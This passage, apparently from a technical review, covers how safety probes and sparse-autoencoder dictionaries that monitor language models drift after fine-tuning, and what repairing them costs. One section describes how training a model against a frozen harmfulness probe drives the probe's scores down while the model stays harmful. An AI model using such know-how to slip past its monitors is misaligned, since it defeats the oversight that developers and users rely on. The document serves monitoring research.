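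Features appeared and disappeared about 40 times as fast in the first 1,000 steps as afterwards, and the rate at which new ones appeared fell by roughly another factor of ten by the end. Even a low rate can add up over a long run. The remaining 142,000 steps would produce about 3.5 times as many new features as the first 1,000 did if the rate were a fortieth of the early rate, and about a third as many if it were one four-hundredth.

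Features active in many contexts lasted longest. In Pythia-160M, 43% of the features in the broadest quarter at step 1,000 survived to the end, compared with 0.6% in the narrowest quarter. The figures for Pythia-410M were 38% and 0.4%. Narrow features, such as a feature for one kind of dangerous request, may be the ones a safety team most wants to follow.

Part of this turnover probably comes from the dictionaries rather than from changes in the model. Paulo and Belrose found that dictionaries trained on the same model can share as few as 30% of their features when only their random starting values differ. Stecher and colleagues used a different matching rule and counted only features active on at least 0.5% of tokens, which should exclude many unstable ones. But they trained each dictionary on only about 256,000 activations, while Galichin and colleagues used 2 billion tokens. As a check,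 Stecher and colleagues repeated the analysis with new random starting values and with larger training budgets.

Stecher and colleagues also found that a feature's activations settle before its direction does. They studied about 50 long-lived features in each model. At step 1,000, these features were already active on much the same tokens as at the end of training, but their directions were still nearly unrelated to the final ones. Putting the old directions into the final dictionary of Pythia-160M added 0.96 to the cross-entropy loss, slightly more than the 0.90 added by removing the features. A label that describes what activates a feature can therefore stay accurate while the stored direction becomes useless for reconstruction.

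That increase in loss comes mainly from features that mean little to a human reader. Removing 19 of the 51 features added 0.91 to the loss. Most of these 19 represent things like broken characters and word fragments. Removing the other 32, which had clearer labels, added 0.001.

Stecher and colleagues predict that fine-tuning will also rotate directions while leaving the activations of the long-lived features intact, but they haven't tested this. Galichin and colleagues describe nearly the opposite for chat tuning, in which old directions activate on different tokens. Their method can't rule out rotation, because a fixed encoder applied to rotated activations will also produce different active features.

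A crosscoder avoids some of the matching problem. For *Crosscoding Through Time*, Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025) trained crosscoders on pairs and triplets of checkpoints, including Pythia-1B after 1, 4 and 286 billion tokens. Features went from detecting particular tokens to detecting groups of them, such as nouns formed from verbs, and kept changing after the model's accuracy had levelled off. Replacing activations with the crosscoder's reconstructions mostly added less than 0.2 to the loss, but about 0.35 when the checkpoints were furthest apart.

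*Learning to Read Out* (2026) comes closest to testing one frozen dictionary over a full pretraining run. Its dictionaries describe the matrix that turns Pythia-160M's final activations into scores for the next token, not the activations themselves. A dictionary trained on the last checkpoint failed on early ones. A dictionary trained across checkpoints reconstructed both early and late ones, but it needed a separate encoder and decoder for each checkpoint. The test also applied a late dictionary to earlier checkpoints, whereas a developer needs an old dictionary to work on a newer model.

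### Why pretraining is a poor guide to later drift

Much of the turnover in pretraining happens while the model is still learning to predict text at all. Pythia-160M's loss was above 5 at step 1,000 and about 2.9 at the end. A deployed model has passed this stage, and developers usually fine-tune it on far less text and at a lower learning rate, so the early birth and death rates would greatly overstate the drift from an ordinary update.

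Drift rates from late in pretraining could understate the drift during fine-tuning. Pretraining uses much the same mixture of text throughout, so its late steps refine what the model already does. Fine-tuning may introduce a new chat format, task or reward, and can push the activations in one direction for the whole run.

Readability can rise or fall during training. Ravulapalli and Chadha tested every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B and found that the accuracy of refitted probes rose from 0.261 to 0.972 during pretraining, whereas it fell in the coding run. Most of the detailed results in the pretraining studies are for models with 1.4 billion parameters or fewer, and none of these studies measures a probe's false-positive rate at a fixed threshold.

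### When training uses the probe's score

The drift described so far is a side effect of training for other goals. A developer can also train a model directly to lower a probe's score. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) tests this with probes for harmful and dishonest text. The harmfulness tests use Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and a version of Llama 3 8B Instruct whose refusals the researchers had removed.

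At each of 50 steps, the model writes completions to harmful and benign prompts, and the probe gives every token with activation h a score z(h) = w·h + b, where a positive score means harmful. The training loss is

L = average over tokens of max(0, 1 + z(h)) + β · KL,

where the KL term penalises changes in the model's predictions on ordinary instructions. The first term reaches zero when every token scores −1 or lower.

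For any token with a probe score above −1, the gradient of that term with respect to h is w, regardless of the text. If the probe is frozen, every step therefore pushes the activations in the same direction, as in the worst case at the start of this section. The model can bring every score down to −1 by moving all its activations along −w, without changing what it writes.

The study compares three ways of handling the probe after each model update: leaving it frozen, continuing to train it from its current weights, or discarding it and training a new one. The table gives the results for training against a single linear probe. The last two columns show the AUC of a fresh probe fitted after training, at its best layer.

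| Probe during training | Harmful behaviour | Fresh probe, Mistral | Fresh probe, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training against a probe | Unchanged | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Frozen | Remains high although the probe's loss reaches zero | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Continuously updated | Falls substantially | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Retrained from scratch | Falls by a similar amount | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Frozen probes failed because their scores for harmful and benign completions both fell until both groups were on the benign side of the decision boundary. The two groups were still separable, so a new threshold might have restored much of the frozen probe's performance, as it does after many ordinary updates.

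Updating the probe prevents this kind of evasion. The researchers refit it on a fixed set of 750 harmful and 750 benign completions, run through the current model. If training moves both groups by the same amount, the new boundary moves with them, so the shift doesn't evade the probe. The updated and retrained probes ended up as much as 90° from the original. Some of that angle may come from the fitting itself, since two probes trained on an unchanged model can also differ. Refitting several probes on the original model would give a baseline for that difference.

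After all three regimes, a fresh linear probe could read harmfulness about as well as before, at least at the best layer. Retraining from scratch made some later layers harder to read. Training against a set of 16 non-linear probes lowered the AUC of a fresh linear probe by 0.02 to 0.04. In a separate experiment on honesty with Qwen3-14B, continuously updated linear probes raised the model's score from 0.47 to 0.63 on a test of lying under pressure. The AUC of a fresh probe fell from 0.99 to 0.98.

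These results don't show that training against probes is safe for monitoring in general. The runs were short, and the KL term kept the models close to their starting points. The tests of readability also used texts the trained model hadn't written, so a fresh probe might separate those texts well and still miss harmful content in the model's own new style. The paper cites earlier work by Cundy and Gleave (2025) and by Taufeeque and colleagues (2026) in which models sometimes learned to evade a detector, depending on the detector's quality and the training method.

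Harmful behaviour also fell partly because many of the trained models' responses to harmful prompts were broken or repetitive text, especially from Mistral. At most 1% of the responses were explicit refusals. Broken text wasn't a problem in the honesty runs.

A developer who trains a model against a probe shouldn't then use the same frozen probe to monitor that model. The probe's scores are low because training lowered them, and when the probe was kept frozen during training, they were low even though the model remained harmful.

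### Models that keep learning

No published study appears to have tested a frozen probe or an old dictionary on a language model that keeps learning while in use, including one that adjusts its weights as it processes an input (test-time learning). Research on continual learning, where a model is trained on one task after another, does use probes, but usually to answer a different question.

*Forgetting, plasticity, and co-observation* (2026), for example, trains a new linear classifier at every evaluation. *Revisiting Continual Learning in Language Models* (2026) does the same and finds that, for most models and training methods, new classifiers recover the old tasks almost as well after later training as before. The paper points out that a new classifier can't distinguish an unchanged representation from one that has shifted but is still readable. If the representation has shifted, the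 old classifier could fail completely.

*Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) reports that models trained on an artificial grammar lose behaviour quickly during fine-tuning, while their representations drift more slowly. It fits probes on sentences that use the grammar rules kept in fine-tuning, then applies those probes to sentences that use the deleted rules. This tests whether a probe transfers between kinds of input, not between checkpoints. If deployed models follow the same pattern, a model could stop showing a behaviour long before a probe for it stopped working.

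The reinforcement-learning run on coding shows that a frozen probe can lose accuracy at one checkpoint after another when the reward stays the same. A model that keeps learning from one kind of user or task might drift in a similarly consistent direction. With more varied data, some of the changes might cancel out. The mathematics run suggests that drift depends on the learning rate as well as the number of steps, so little drift in one period doesn't guarantee little drift in the next.

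If test-time learning updates a separate copy of the weights for each conversation, there is no single updated checkpoint to test, and a probe might work on one copy and fail on another. Researchers could measure this variation by training many copies of a model on different conversations and running the original probe, at its original threshold, on the same benign and harmful prompts in every copy.

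## Repairing probes and dictionaries without retraining them from scratch

Repairs range from recomputing a single number to training on millions of tokens, and each one fixes only some of the stored parts of a probe or dictionary. The probe repairs that need the least compute correct the false-positive rate but don't change how the probe ranks inputs. Dictionary repairs mostly aim to improve reconstruction, and nobody has checked how they affect the feature labels.

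### A new threshold

To reset a probe's threshold, a developer runs the stored benign prompts through the updated model, scores them with the probe and uses the original rule to set a threshold from the new scores. The probe's weights and standardisation stay the same. The developer needs no new labels, but must have kept the prompts and not just their old scores.

Shire and Kim tested this on the nine cases of their first phase, in which the false-positive rate had risen to between 1.6 and 17 times its old value. The new threshold brought the average rate back to between 0.98 and 1.02 times its target. With a fresh set of 1,000 benign prompts in place of the stored ones, the range was 0.96 to 1.02. Re-setting the threshold also brought the small neural-network probe's false-positive rate back to within a factor of two of its target in all nine cases. The old threshold did not flag too little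 in any of these cases, but Shire and Kim also shifted all the scores artificially by up to three standard deviations in either direction, and a new threshold corrected for those shifts too.

The repair doesn't always restore the original detection rate. On Aegis 2.0, the probe for Mistral-7B v0.1 caught 40% of harmful prompts before the update to the chat version and 35% afterwards with the new threshold. In the first-phase cases that didn't involve Mistral, detection after the repair was close to its original level or higher.

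The stored prompts must also resemble the benign prompts the probe will process in use. According to Shire and Kim, *The Base Case* found that re-setting a threshold restores the rate only if the benign inputs come from the population used to validate the old one. The developer must also protect the stored prompts from tampering, because they determine the threshold.

### Repairs that use live traffic

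A developer without stored prompts could repair a probe using unlabelled traffic. Quantile transfer changes the threshold so that the same fraction of prompts reaches it after the update as before. If 14 of 1,000 recent prompts reached the old threshold before the update, the new threshold is the score that 14 of 1,000 prompts reach afterwards. Restandardisation keeps the threshold and recomputes the mean and standard deviation of each coordinate on the updated model. The table shows the results of both methods in Shire and Kim's first phase.

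| What changes | Prompts used | False-positive rate ÷ target |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold, by rank | Traffic, 1% harmful before and after | 0.98–1.09 |
| Threshold, by rank | Traffic, 1% harmful before, 5% after | 0.12–0.31 |
| Means and standard deviations | The probe's training prompts, half harmful | 1.01–1.71 |
| Means and standard deviations | Traffic, 1% harmful | 4.7–24.4 |

Quantile transfer fails when the share of harmful prompts changes. If the share rises, the probe catches a smaller fraction of them. Suppose the old threshold flagged 14 prompts in a sample of 1,000, ten of them benign and four of them from the sample's ten harmful prompts. If the next 1,000 prompts include 50 harmful ones, these will get most of the 14 highest scores, so the threshold rises. The probe can then catch at most 14 of the 50, or 28%, down from 40%. Shire and Kim measured 21 to 23% on Aegis 2.0 when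 the harmful share rose from 1% to 5%.

Restandardisation on traffic fails because traffic contains a much smaller share of harmful prompts than the training set. Half of the training set was harmful, so under the original means a score near zero lay between the two classes. Suppose benign prompts average −3, harmful ones average +3 and the probe's offset is zero. If the developer recomputes the means on traffic that is almost all benign, the average benign score rises from −3 to about 0, and many more benign prompts reach the old threshold. Restandardisation on traffic did worse than no repair in eight of the nine cases.

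Restandardising on the original training prompts avoids the problem because the mix of classes stays the same. A similar repair may work for compressed models. Shire and Kim report that *Frozen Input-Harm Probes Under Compression* recomputed only the means and recovered most of the detection its frozen probes had lost. They also cite *Rankings Survive, Scales Drift* for the result that no correction computed from unlabelled scores alone can be calibrated for every update.

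### Realignment maps

None of the repairs so far can undo a rotation of the direction that separates the classes. A realignment map addresses this by converting the updated model's activations back to the old coordinates before the frozen probe reads them. To fit one, a developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both models. Let xᵢ be the old model's activation for prompt i, yᵢ the new model's, and x̄ and ȳ the averages. The map sends a new activation y to

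x̃ = x̄ + A(y − ȳ).

There are two common ways to choose the matrix A. The least-squares version, also known as ridge regression, minimises the prediction error plus a penalty on large entries:

Σᵢ ‖(xᵢ − x̄) − A(yᵢ − ȳ)‖² + λ‖A‖².

If S_xy = Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ)ᵀ and S_yy = Σᵢ (yᵢ − ȳ)(yᵢ − ȳ)ᵀ, the solution is

A = S_xy (S_yy + λI)⁻¹.

The orthogonal version, or Procrustes map, minimises the same error without the penalty but requires AᵀA = I. The solution is A = UVᵀ, where UDVᵀ is the singular value decomposition of S_xy. This map can rotate or reflect the activations, while the least-squares map can also stretch or shrink them.

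A realigned probe is still linear, so it runs as fast as the original. It has a new offset and the weights Aᵀv, where v is the frozen weight vector with each entry divided by that coordinate's standard deviation. But the developer needs the old checkpoint, or its saved activations, to fit the map.

Linear maps can transfer probes even between models of different sizes, which differ much more than a model and its updated version. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) trained linear maps between such models. They mapped activations from Pythia-160M into the activation space of Pythia-70M and applied probes trained on the smaller model. On average over eight classification tasks, these probes were about as accurate as probes trained directly on the larger model.

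Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, property, fine-tuning update, layer and training sample, using three different updates. Of these, 105 didn't need repair. Realignment repaired all the other 111, including 51 for privacy, 27 for harmfulness, 24 for high stakes and nine for refusal. Duan fitted the maps on prompts separate from the test prompts. As a check, Duan also tried random orthogonal maps and maps fitted on mismatched pairs of activations, and both made the probes much worse.

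A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half the lost AUC or brought the AUC above 0.70. Read literally, the second condition is lenient, because a harmfulness probe that fell from 0.95 to 0.88 would count as repaired at 0.75. The repaired probes far exceeded the criterion. The privacy probes, which had lost 0.13 to 0.15 AUC, returned to between 0.853 and 0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates. The harmfulness probes reached 0.954 to 0.958, compared with 0.951 before the updates.

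Shire and Kim report less uniform results in *Fighting the Drift*. Label-free alignment closed much of the gap between frozen and refitted probes, but sometimes it did not match the refitted probe or did worse than the frozen one.

### Why a realigned probe can still have the wrong alarm rate

Shire and Kim tested both kinds of map on the false-positive rate. They fitted the maps on the 1,000 stored benign prompts and left the probe and its threshold unchanged. The table shows the number of cases in which the false-positive rate was still too high or too low by more than a factor of 1.5.

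| Group | Least-squares map | Orthogonal map |
|---|---|---|
| First phase | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Second phase | 9 of 9 | 4 of 9 |
| LoRA fine-tunes of Mistral-7B | 9 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

These failures are consistent with Duan's result because the two studies measured different things. Duan counted a repair as successful if the AUC recovered, and didn't measure the false-positive rate at the old threshold. Shire and Kim's realigned probes also passed a version of Duan's AUC test in every case. Their frozen probes passed too, so realignment had no lost ranking to restore. Realignment kept or restored the ranking in both studies, but only Shire and Kim measured what happens at the old threshold.

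A least-squares map can preserve the ranking of scores and still change the alarm rate, because its predictions usually vary less than the values they predict. If realigned benign scores have the right mean but only 90% of their original spread, a threshold set for a 1% false-positive rate would flag about 0.5% of benign inputs. If the harmful scores shrink by the same factor around the same point, the AUC doesn't change.

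Shrinkage is likely when the map is fitted on few prompts. In a model with 4,096 coordinates, A has about 16.8 million entries, while 1,000 activations contain only about 4.1 million numbers. The penalty makes the problem solvable by pulling uncertain entries towards zero. Shrinkage is a plausible cause of the errors, but the experiments don't isolate its effect, and it can't explain all of them. The two-moment model, which accounts for changes in mean and spread, predicted the realigned rate to within a factor of 1.5 in only 56% of tests in the first group and 63% in the second.

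An orthogonal map has no such shrinkage, and the two-moment model predicted its results to within the same factor every time. But an orthogonal map can't narrow the spread of the scores if the update widened it.

It isn't clear that the orthogonal map is better in general. In a separate test, Shire and Kim fitted both maps on a larger set that included harmful prompts, and the least-squares map was not clearly worse than no repair for any of seven updates. Averaged over all layers, the orthogonal map gave a more accurate false-positive rate than the least-squares map for only two of the seven updates, but for six when the probes were weakly regularised.

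After realigning a probe, a developer should run the stored benign prompts through it and set a new threshold. The map used for realignment can restore the probe's ranking of prompts, so the new benign scores are then enough to set the threshold. Where possible, the developer should use different benign prompts to fit the map and to set the threshold, because a map fits the prompts it was trained on better than others.

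### Refitting on labelled prompts

Refitting a probe on the updated model doesn't always require new labels. Whether a prompt asks for something harmful depends on its text, so the developer can run the original training prompts through the new model and reuse their labels. But labels that describe the model's own behaviour must be collected again. If a probe predicts whether a response will be unsafe, the updated model must write new responses, and someone has to label them.

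When fine-tuning preserves a probe's ranking, refitting the probe helps little. Shire and Kim refitted probes on chat models, and in all eight comparisons the refitted probes had a slightly higher AUC than the original probes had on the base models, with a median difference of 0.006. When fine-tuning damaged the ranking in Duan's tests, refitting and realignment each recovered nearly all the loss.

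A refit also discards the old decision rule, so the new probe needs a new threshold. Because it may rely on different cues, it also needs to be tested on the kinds of prompt where the old probe made mistakes. Duan proposed two intermediate repairs, recalibrating the scores and training a small classifier on a few labels. Realignment met the criterion every time, so neither repair was needed, and the experiments don't show how well they work.

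### Probes built on distances to anchor prompts

A developer can also design a probe so that it needs less repair. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, by Bakker and Louizos, replaces each activation with its angles to the activations of a fixed set of prompts, known as anchors. For k anchors a₁, …, a_k, the probe reads

r(x) = [s(h(x), h(a₁)), …, s(h(x), h(a_k))],

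where s(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖)) is the angle between two vectors. A local anchored probe does this at one layer. A global one first joins the activations from several layers into one long vector and then measures the angles.

Suppose two anchors have activations (1, 0) and (0, 1), and a prompt has activation (1, 1), which is at 45° to both. If an update rotates all activations by 30° and the developer runs the anchors through the new model, the angles are still 45°. If the developer keeps the old anchor activations, the angles become 75° and 15°. New anchor activations should therefore work better.

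Bakker and Louizos tested this on XSTest with two sizes of Qwen2.5. They trained probes on the original models, froze the probes, and fine-tuned the models on 256 or 512 refusal examples. The table gives the average change in AUC, in hundredths. The global probes joined six layers, and the standard and local columns average results from the same six. The first two anchored columns use the old anchor activations.

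| Model and update | Standard | Local anchored | Global anchored | Global, new anchors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3B, QLoRA, 256 examples | −9.3 | −7.4 | −4.2 | −3.4 |
| 3B, QLoRA, 512 | −9.8 | −7.1 | −3.3 | −5.8 |
| 3B, LoRA, 256 | −9.7 | −6.8 | −3.3 | −3.2 |
| 3B, LoRA, 512 | −8.0 | −4.0 | −3.6 | −6.5 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 256 | −4.8 | −6.7 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| 7B, QLoRA, 512 | −5.8 | −7.5 | −1.2 | −1.5 |
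| 7B, LoRA, 256 | −8.1 | −13.0 | −0.3 | −0.4 |
| 7B, LoRA, 512 | −5.1 | −6.5 | −0.4 | −0.9 |

Global anchored probes lost much less than standard ones in every row. When the 3B model was quantised, standard probes lost 3.6 with 4-bit NF4 and 2.3 with 8-bit INT8, while global anchored probes lost 0.3 with each.

The benefit may come from combining layers rather than from the anchors. Local anchored probes did worse than standard ones on the 7B model, and running the anchors through the updated model didn't reliably help the global probes. A standard probe uses a single layer, so an update that disturbs that layer can make the probe less accurate, while a global probe can still use five others. An ordinary linear probe trained on all six layers together would show how much the anchors contribute, but the staleness tables don't include one.

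When Bakker and Louizos used the cosine instead of the angle, the global probes on the 3B model lost 0.063 to 0.077 AUC, about twice as much as with the angle. The tables report only AUC, so they don't show whether an anchored probe's old threshold still gives the intended false-positive rate.

The anchors have a clearer advantage when a new release changes the width of the residual stream, because the probe takes k numbers as input whatever the width. Results from such transfers vary by task. On BeaverTails, probes transferred without any labels from the new model had an average AUC of 0.864, compared with 0.949 for anchored probes trained on each model. The source probe was chosen by its performance on other models. A transferred probe for predicting whether a solution to a math problem would be correct had an AUC of only 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, while a probe trained on that model reached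 0.787.

### Continuing a dictionary's training

The simplest repair for a dictionary is to keep training it on the updated model's activations. Kissane and colleagues took a dictionary trained on 800 million tokens from the Mistral-7B base model and trained it on another 5 million tokens run through the chat model. They kept the original sparsity penalty and learning rate, raising the rate gradually at the start and reducing it to zero over the last fifth of the run. They also cut the batch size from 4,096 activations to 256, which works out to about 19,500 steps, a tenth as many as in the original training.

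The repaired dictionary reconstructed the chat model's activations about as well as a chat dictionary trained from scratch on 800 million tokens, and it used fewer active features on average. The test included the unusually large activations that the unrepaired base dictionary reconstructed badly. The repair used the first set of training choices tried, so a better set may exist.

Kissane and colleagues did not test whether the repaired dictionary's features are as easy to interpret as the new one's. Low error and few active features don't show whether they are. Some features may have kept their meaning, while others may have shifted to cover newlines or the start-of-text marker. The extra training also used ordinary text from the Pile, so the dictionary was trained on few of the chat markers that activate many chat-only features.

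Continued training makes old labels easier to check. Each feature keeps its position in the dictionary, so a researcher can compare its old and new directions and re-score its label on the updated model. If the dictionary is instead trained from new random values, positions no longer match old features to new ones. A large change in direction would show which labels to check first, though a small change wouldn't prove that a label still holds.

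It is also unclear how much a model can change before this repair stops working. Mistral's base dictionary already worked fairly well on the chat model, but Gemma v1 2B's failed outright, and 5 million tokens might not be enough to repair it.

### Carrying a dictionary across with an affine map

When the activations have moved too far for the old dictionary to be a good starting point, a developer can first translate it. Chen and colleagues did this between models of different sizes. They trained two affine maps at once, one from the new model's activations to the old coordinates and one back:

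x_old ≈ P x_new + p and x_new ≈ Q x_old + q.

The training loss is the squared error of both maps plus a penalty if applying one after the other doesn't return the original activation. To use the old dictionary on the new model, one could convert each activation to the old coordinates, reconstruct it there and convert the result back. Because both maps are affine, the same computation can be written as a new dictionary:

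W′_enc = W_enc P and b′_enc = W_enc p + b_enc

W′_dec = Q W_dec and b′_dec = Q b_dec + q.

The new dictionary has the same number of features in the same order. P changes what each feature detects, and Q changes the direction it writes.

The translated dictionary works only moderately well by itself. For the step from Gemma 2 2B to 9B, Chen and colleagues report unexplained variances of 0.21 and 0.42, apparently for the original dictionary and its translation. Part of the error comes from the maps between the models. Converting the larger model's activations to the smaller model's coordinates and back, without a dictionary, raised the larger model's loss by 13% for Gemma, 4.7% for Pythia and 1.4% for GPT-2. The smaller model's residual stream has fewer dimensions, so the translated features can't cover all of the larger model's dimensions. This limit wouldn't apply to two checkpoints of the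 same width.

Translation is more useful as a starting point for further training. On Pythia-160M, a dictionary that started from the translated version reached about 90% explained variance with 30 to 50% less computation than one that started from random values. This comparison includes the computation used to train the maps but assumes the activations are already stored. For small dictionaries, training the maps took more computation than it saved.

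The features also stayed closer to their starting directions than features trained from random values, which suggests that some labels could still apply afterward. But when Chen and colleagues used the maps to transfer directions that make a model answer in another language, the transfer worked well for some languages and hardly at all for others. They also found that features for meaning transfer differently from those for text structure. A developer would therefore have to check each feature's label.

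These experiments compared small and large models from one family, not checkpoints from before and after an update. After an ordinary fine-tune, the old and new coordinates may be so similar that the maps offer little benefit over continuing to train the old dictionary. The maps could help more in cases like Gemma v1, but nobody appears to have tried them there.

### Keeping fine-tuning within the old dictionary

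A developer who controls the fine-tuning can try to prevent the damage. Morelli and colleagues did this for CLIP by adding the old dictionary to the training loss. For each image, they computed the output vector of the original encoder and that of the encoder being trained, and passed both through the frozen dictionary. If Δr is the change in the output vector and Δs is the change in its feature activations, the first penalty is

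L_resid = ‖Δr − W_dec Δs‖².

It is zero when the dictionary's directions fully account for the change. A second penalty discourages features that were inactive on the same image in the original model:

L_add = (1/m) Σⱼ |sⱼ_new|, summed over features j with sⱼ_original = 0,

where m is the total number of features. The dictionary always has 16 active features, so any new one has to displace an old one. Together, the penalties push the model to change the strengths of features it already uses for an image. The dictionary plays no part once training ends, so the fine-tuned model runs at its usual speed.

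These penalties kept the reconstruction error close to its original level. The plain penalty on any change in the output vector did too, but it preserved fewer of the active features. The dictionary is therefore useful mainly for controlling which features change.

Morelli and colleagues report that this control did not reduce performance on the task. Their method matched or exceeded the best existing methods on ImageNet and on related test sets with altered or unusual images. It also outperformed the comparison methods when they reused the fine-tuned model's representations for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two other image-classification tasks. They acknowledge that the plain penalty already recovers most of the robustness lost in standard fine-tuning.

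The result may not carry over to tasks that need new concepts. CLIP had probably learned most of what it needs for ImageNet from captioned images, so changing the strengths of existing features was enough. A language model that has to learn a new format or skill might lose more performance under the same penalties. Constraining one layer would also leave the others free to change in ways the dictionary can't detect.

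The good scores are also weaker evidence than they would be for an unconstrained model, because the training directly rewarded them. The penalties apply only to images in the fine-tuning data, so a feature could still respond differently to other images. To check, a developer would have to re-score the labels on images not used in fine-tuning.

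## The cost of keeping the tools current

After an update, a developer can refit a probe by running a few thousand labelled prompts through the model once. Training a new dictionary takes hundreds of millions of activations for each layer, and tens of thousands of features or more then need labels. For Mistral-7B, training one dictionary takes roughly 3,000 times as much computation as refitting a probe, and scoring the dictionary's labels can cost more than training it.

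### An estimate for one Mistral-7B dictionary

The Mistral-7B dictionary was originally trained on 800 million tokens and needed only 5 million more to work on the chat model. It reads layer 16 of 32, where the residual stream has 4,096 coordinates, and has about 131,000 features. The figures below are estimates based on these numbers.

The encoder and decoder have about 0.54 billion weights each, or 1.07 billion together. Training takes about six operations per weight per token, two to compute the output and four to compute the gradients. The activations come from a forward pass through half of the model, which has about 3.6 billion weights and takes two operations per weight per token. The total is

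(6 × 1.07 × 10⁹ + 2 × 3.6 × 10⁹) × 8 × 10⁸ ≈ 1.1 × 10¹⁹ operations.

Training for another 5 million tokens takes 1/160 as much compute. A suite with one dictionary per layer takes about 16 times as much compute as a single dictionary, because one pass through the whole model supplies activations for every layer. If each dictionary needed separate forward passes, the suite would take about 32 times as much.

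The table compares these figures with those for refitting a probe at the same layer, assuming 5,000 prompts of 100 tokens each. The times are for a processor that sustains 10¹⁴ operations per second.

| Task | Tokens | Operations | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refit a probe | 0.5 million | 3.6 × 10¹⁵ | 36 seconds |
| Continue training the dictionary | 5 million | 6.8 × 10¹⁶ | 11 minutes |
| Train a new dictionary for one layer | 800 million | 1.1 × 10¹⁹ | 30 hours |
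| Train new dictionaries for all 32 layers | 800 million | 1.8 × 10²⁰ | 20 days |

These differences matter most when there are many updates. A company that hosts 1,000 customers' fine-tunes of Mistral-7B could refit a probe for every fine-tune in about ten hours in total on one such processor. Continuing the dictionary's training for all of them would take eight days, and training a new dictionary for every one would take about three and a half years.

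Real training runs are often slower than operation counts suggest. *ScopeSAE* (2026) trains one dictionary for several layers, which requires an extra backward pass through the model. A run on Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct took 7.91 hours on one A800 GPU for about 100 million tokens, or 3,510 tokens per second. The estimate for Mistral-7B assumes about 7,300 tokens per second, even though that model is several times larger. It also leaves out failed runs and trials of different settings.

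The estimate for the probe leaves out the time needed to label data. If the probe predicts the model's own behaviour, labelling the updated model's responses could easily take longer than the 36 seconds of computation.

### What published dictionary suites cost

Google's suites took far more computation than this estimate. Lieberum and colleagues used over 20% of the computation that went into training GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model. The usual figure for GPT-3 is about 3.1 × 10²³ operations, so they used more than 6 × 10²², or about 350 times the estimate for all 32 layers of Mistral-7B.

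Most of the difference comes from the number of dictionaries and the length of training. Lieberum and colleagues' main release has more than 400 dictionaries, or over 2,000 if each level of sparsity counts separately. The dictionaries cover three places in every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, plus selected layers of the 27B model. Lieberum and colleagues trained each dictionary on 4 to 16 billion tokens, compared with 0.8 billion for the Mistral dictionary. Training a dictionary of 131,000 features on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips took 45 milliseconds per batch of 4,096 activations. At that speed, 8 billion tokens take about 24 hours, not counting the forward passes through Gemma.

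Storage is also a large expense. Lieberum and colleagues saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, including about 100 tebibytes for each location in each layer of the 9B model. They found that storing activations for 10 to 100 days usually costs at most a tenth as much as regenerating them. Saving the activations also let them train many dictionaries with different settings on the same data.

A weight update removes much of this saving, because a dictionary for the new checkpoint needs activations from that checkpoint. In 32-bit precision, the Mistral dictionary's original training set would take about 13 terabytes, while the 5 million activations for continued training take 82 gigabytes.

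Google's second suite, released in December 2025, covers Gemma 3 models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. According to Google DeepMind's announcement, *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the suite required about 110 petabytes of storage, almost five times as much as the first, and has over a trillion trained parameters.

The suite also includes dictionaries that span several layers. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) explain in *Gemma Scope 2* that the computation for these would normally grow with the square of the number of layers, because each feature can write to many layers. Their code skips inactive features, which keeps the growth roughly linear. They also shorten training by starting the multi-layer dictionaries from trained single-layer ones.

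### Separate dictionaries for base and chat models

The two Google suites handle chat models differently. For Gemma 2, Lieberum and colleagues trained most of their dictionaries on base models. They trained separate chat dictionaries only for the 9B model, at three layers, using as many tokens as for base dictionaries of the same size. They trained the chat dictionaries on ordinary pretraining documents placed inside Gemma's chat format.

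Lieberum and colleagues then tested the base and chat dictionaries on 1,024 replies written by the 9B chat model. Both increased the model's loss only a little, the base dictionaries slightly more, but the base dictionaries also left more variance unexplained. Lieberum and colleagues suggest that chat tuning mostly changes the strengths of existing features and also adds some new ones that have little effect on next-token prediction. If that is right, a developer who reuses a base dictionary avoids retraining but may miss features specific to chat.

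For Gemma 3, McDougall and colleagues released a chat version of every dictionary in the suite. They started each one from the corresponding base dictionary and continued training it on the chat model's replies to prompts from two public collections of conversations. They report that this speeds up training and allows direct comparison of the base and chat dictionaries. Google trained the base dictionaries from random values rather than starting from its Gemma 2 dictionaries.

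McDougall and colleagues also write that this approach keeps the features interpretable, but the Mistral-7B experiment they cite didn't test that. So a developer who follows Google's method still needs to check the feature labels.

### The price of new labels

Published prices for labelling features differ by a factor of about 1,000, partly because some include much more checking. Paulo and colleagues estimate that writing one label each for a million features costs $200. In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages*, labelling 540 features cost about $5, and scoring the labels cost another $45.

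A more careful method writes a label, tests it on new examples and revises it over four rounds. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) reports that this takes 13 calls to a language model and costs $0.006 per feature with GPT-4o-mini, which is 34 times the cost of writing a single label. That implies single labels cost about $180 per million features, close to Paulo and colleagues' figure. With the most expensive models, the careful method is projected to cost just under $0.13 per feature.

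*Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), which studies a model that predicts protein structures, gives the highest price. Having a language model judge all 2,048 features of one dictionary would cost about $420.

The table applies each price per feature to the Mistral dictionary. This assumes the price stays the same, although the studies used different models, texts and numbers of examples.

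| Source | What the price covers | Per feature | 131,000 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and colleagues | One label | $0.0002 | $26 |
| *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* | Label revised over four rounds, GPT-4o-mini | $0.006 | $790 |
| *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* | Label and scoring | $0.093 | $12,000 |
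| *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* | Judging by a language model | $0.21 | $27,000 |

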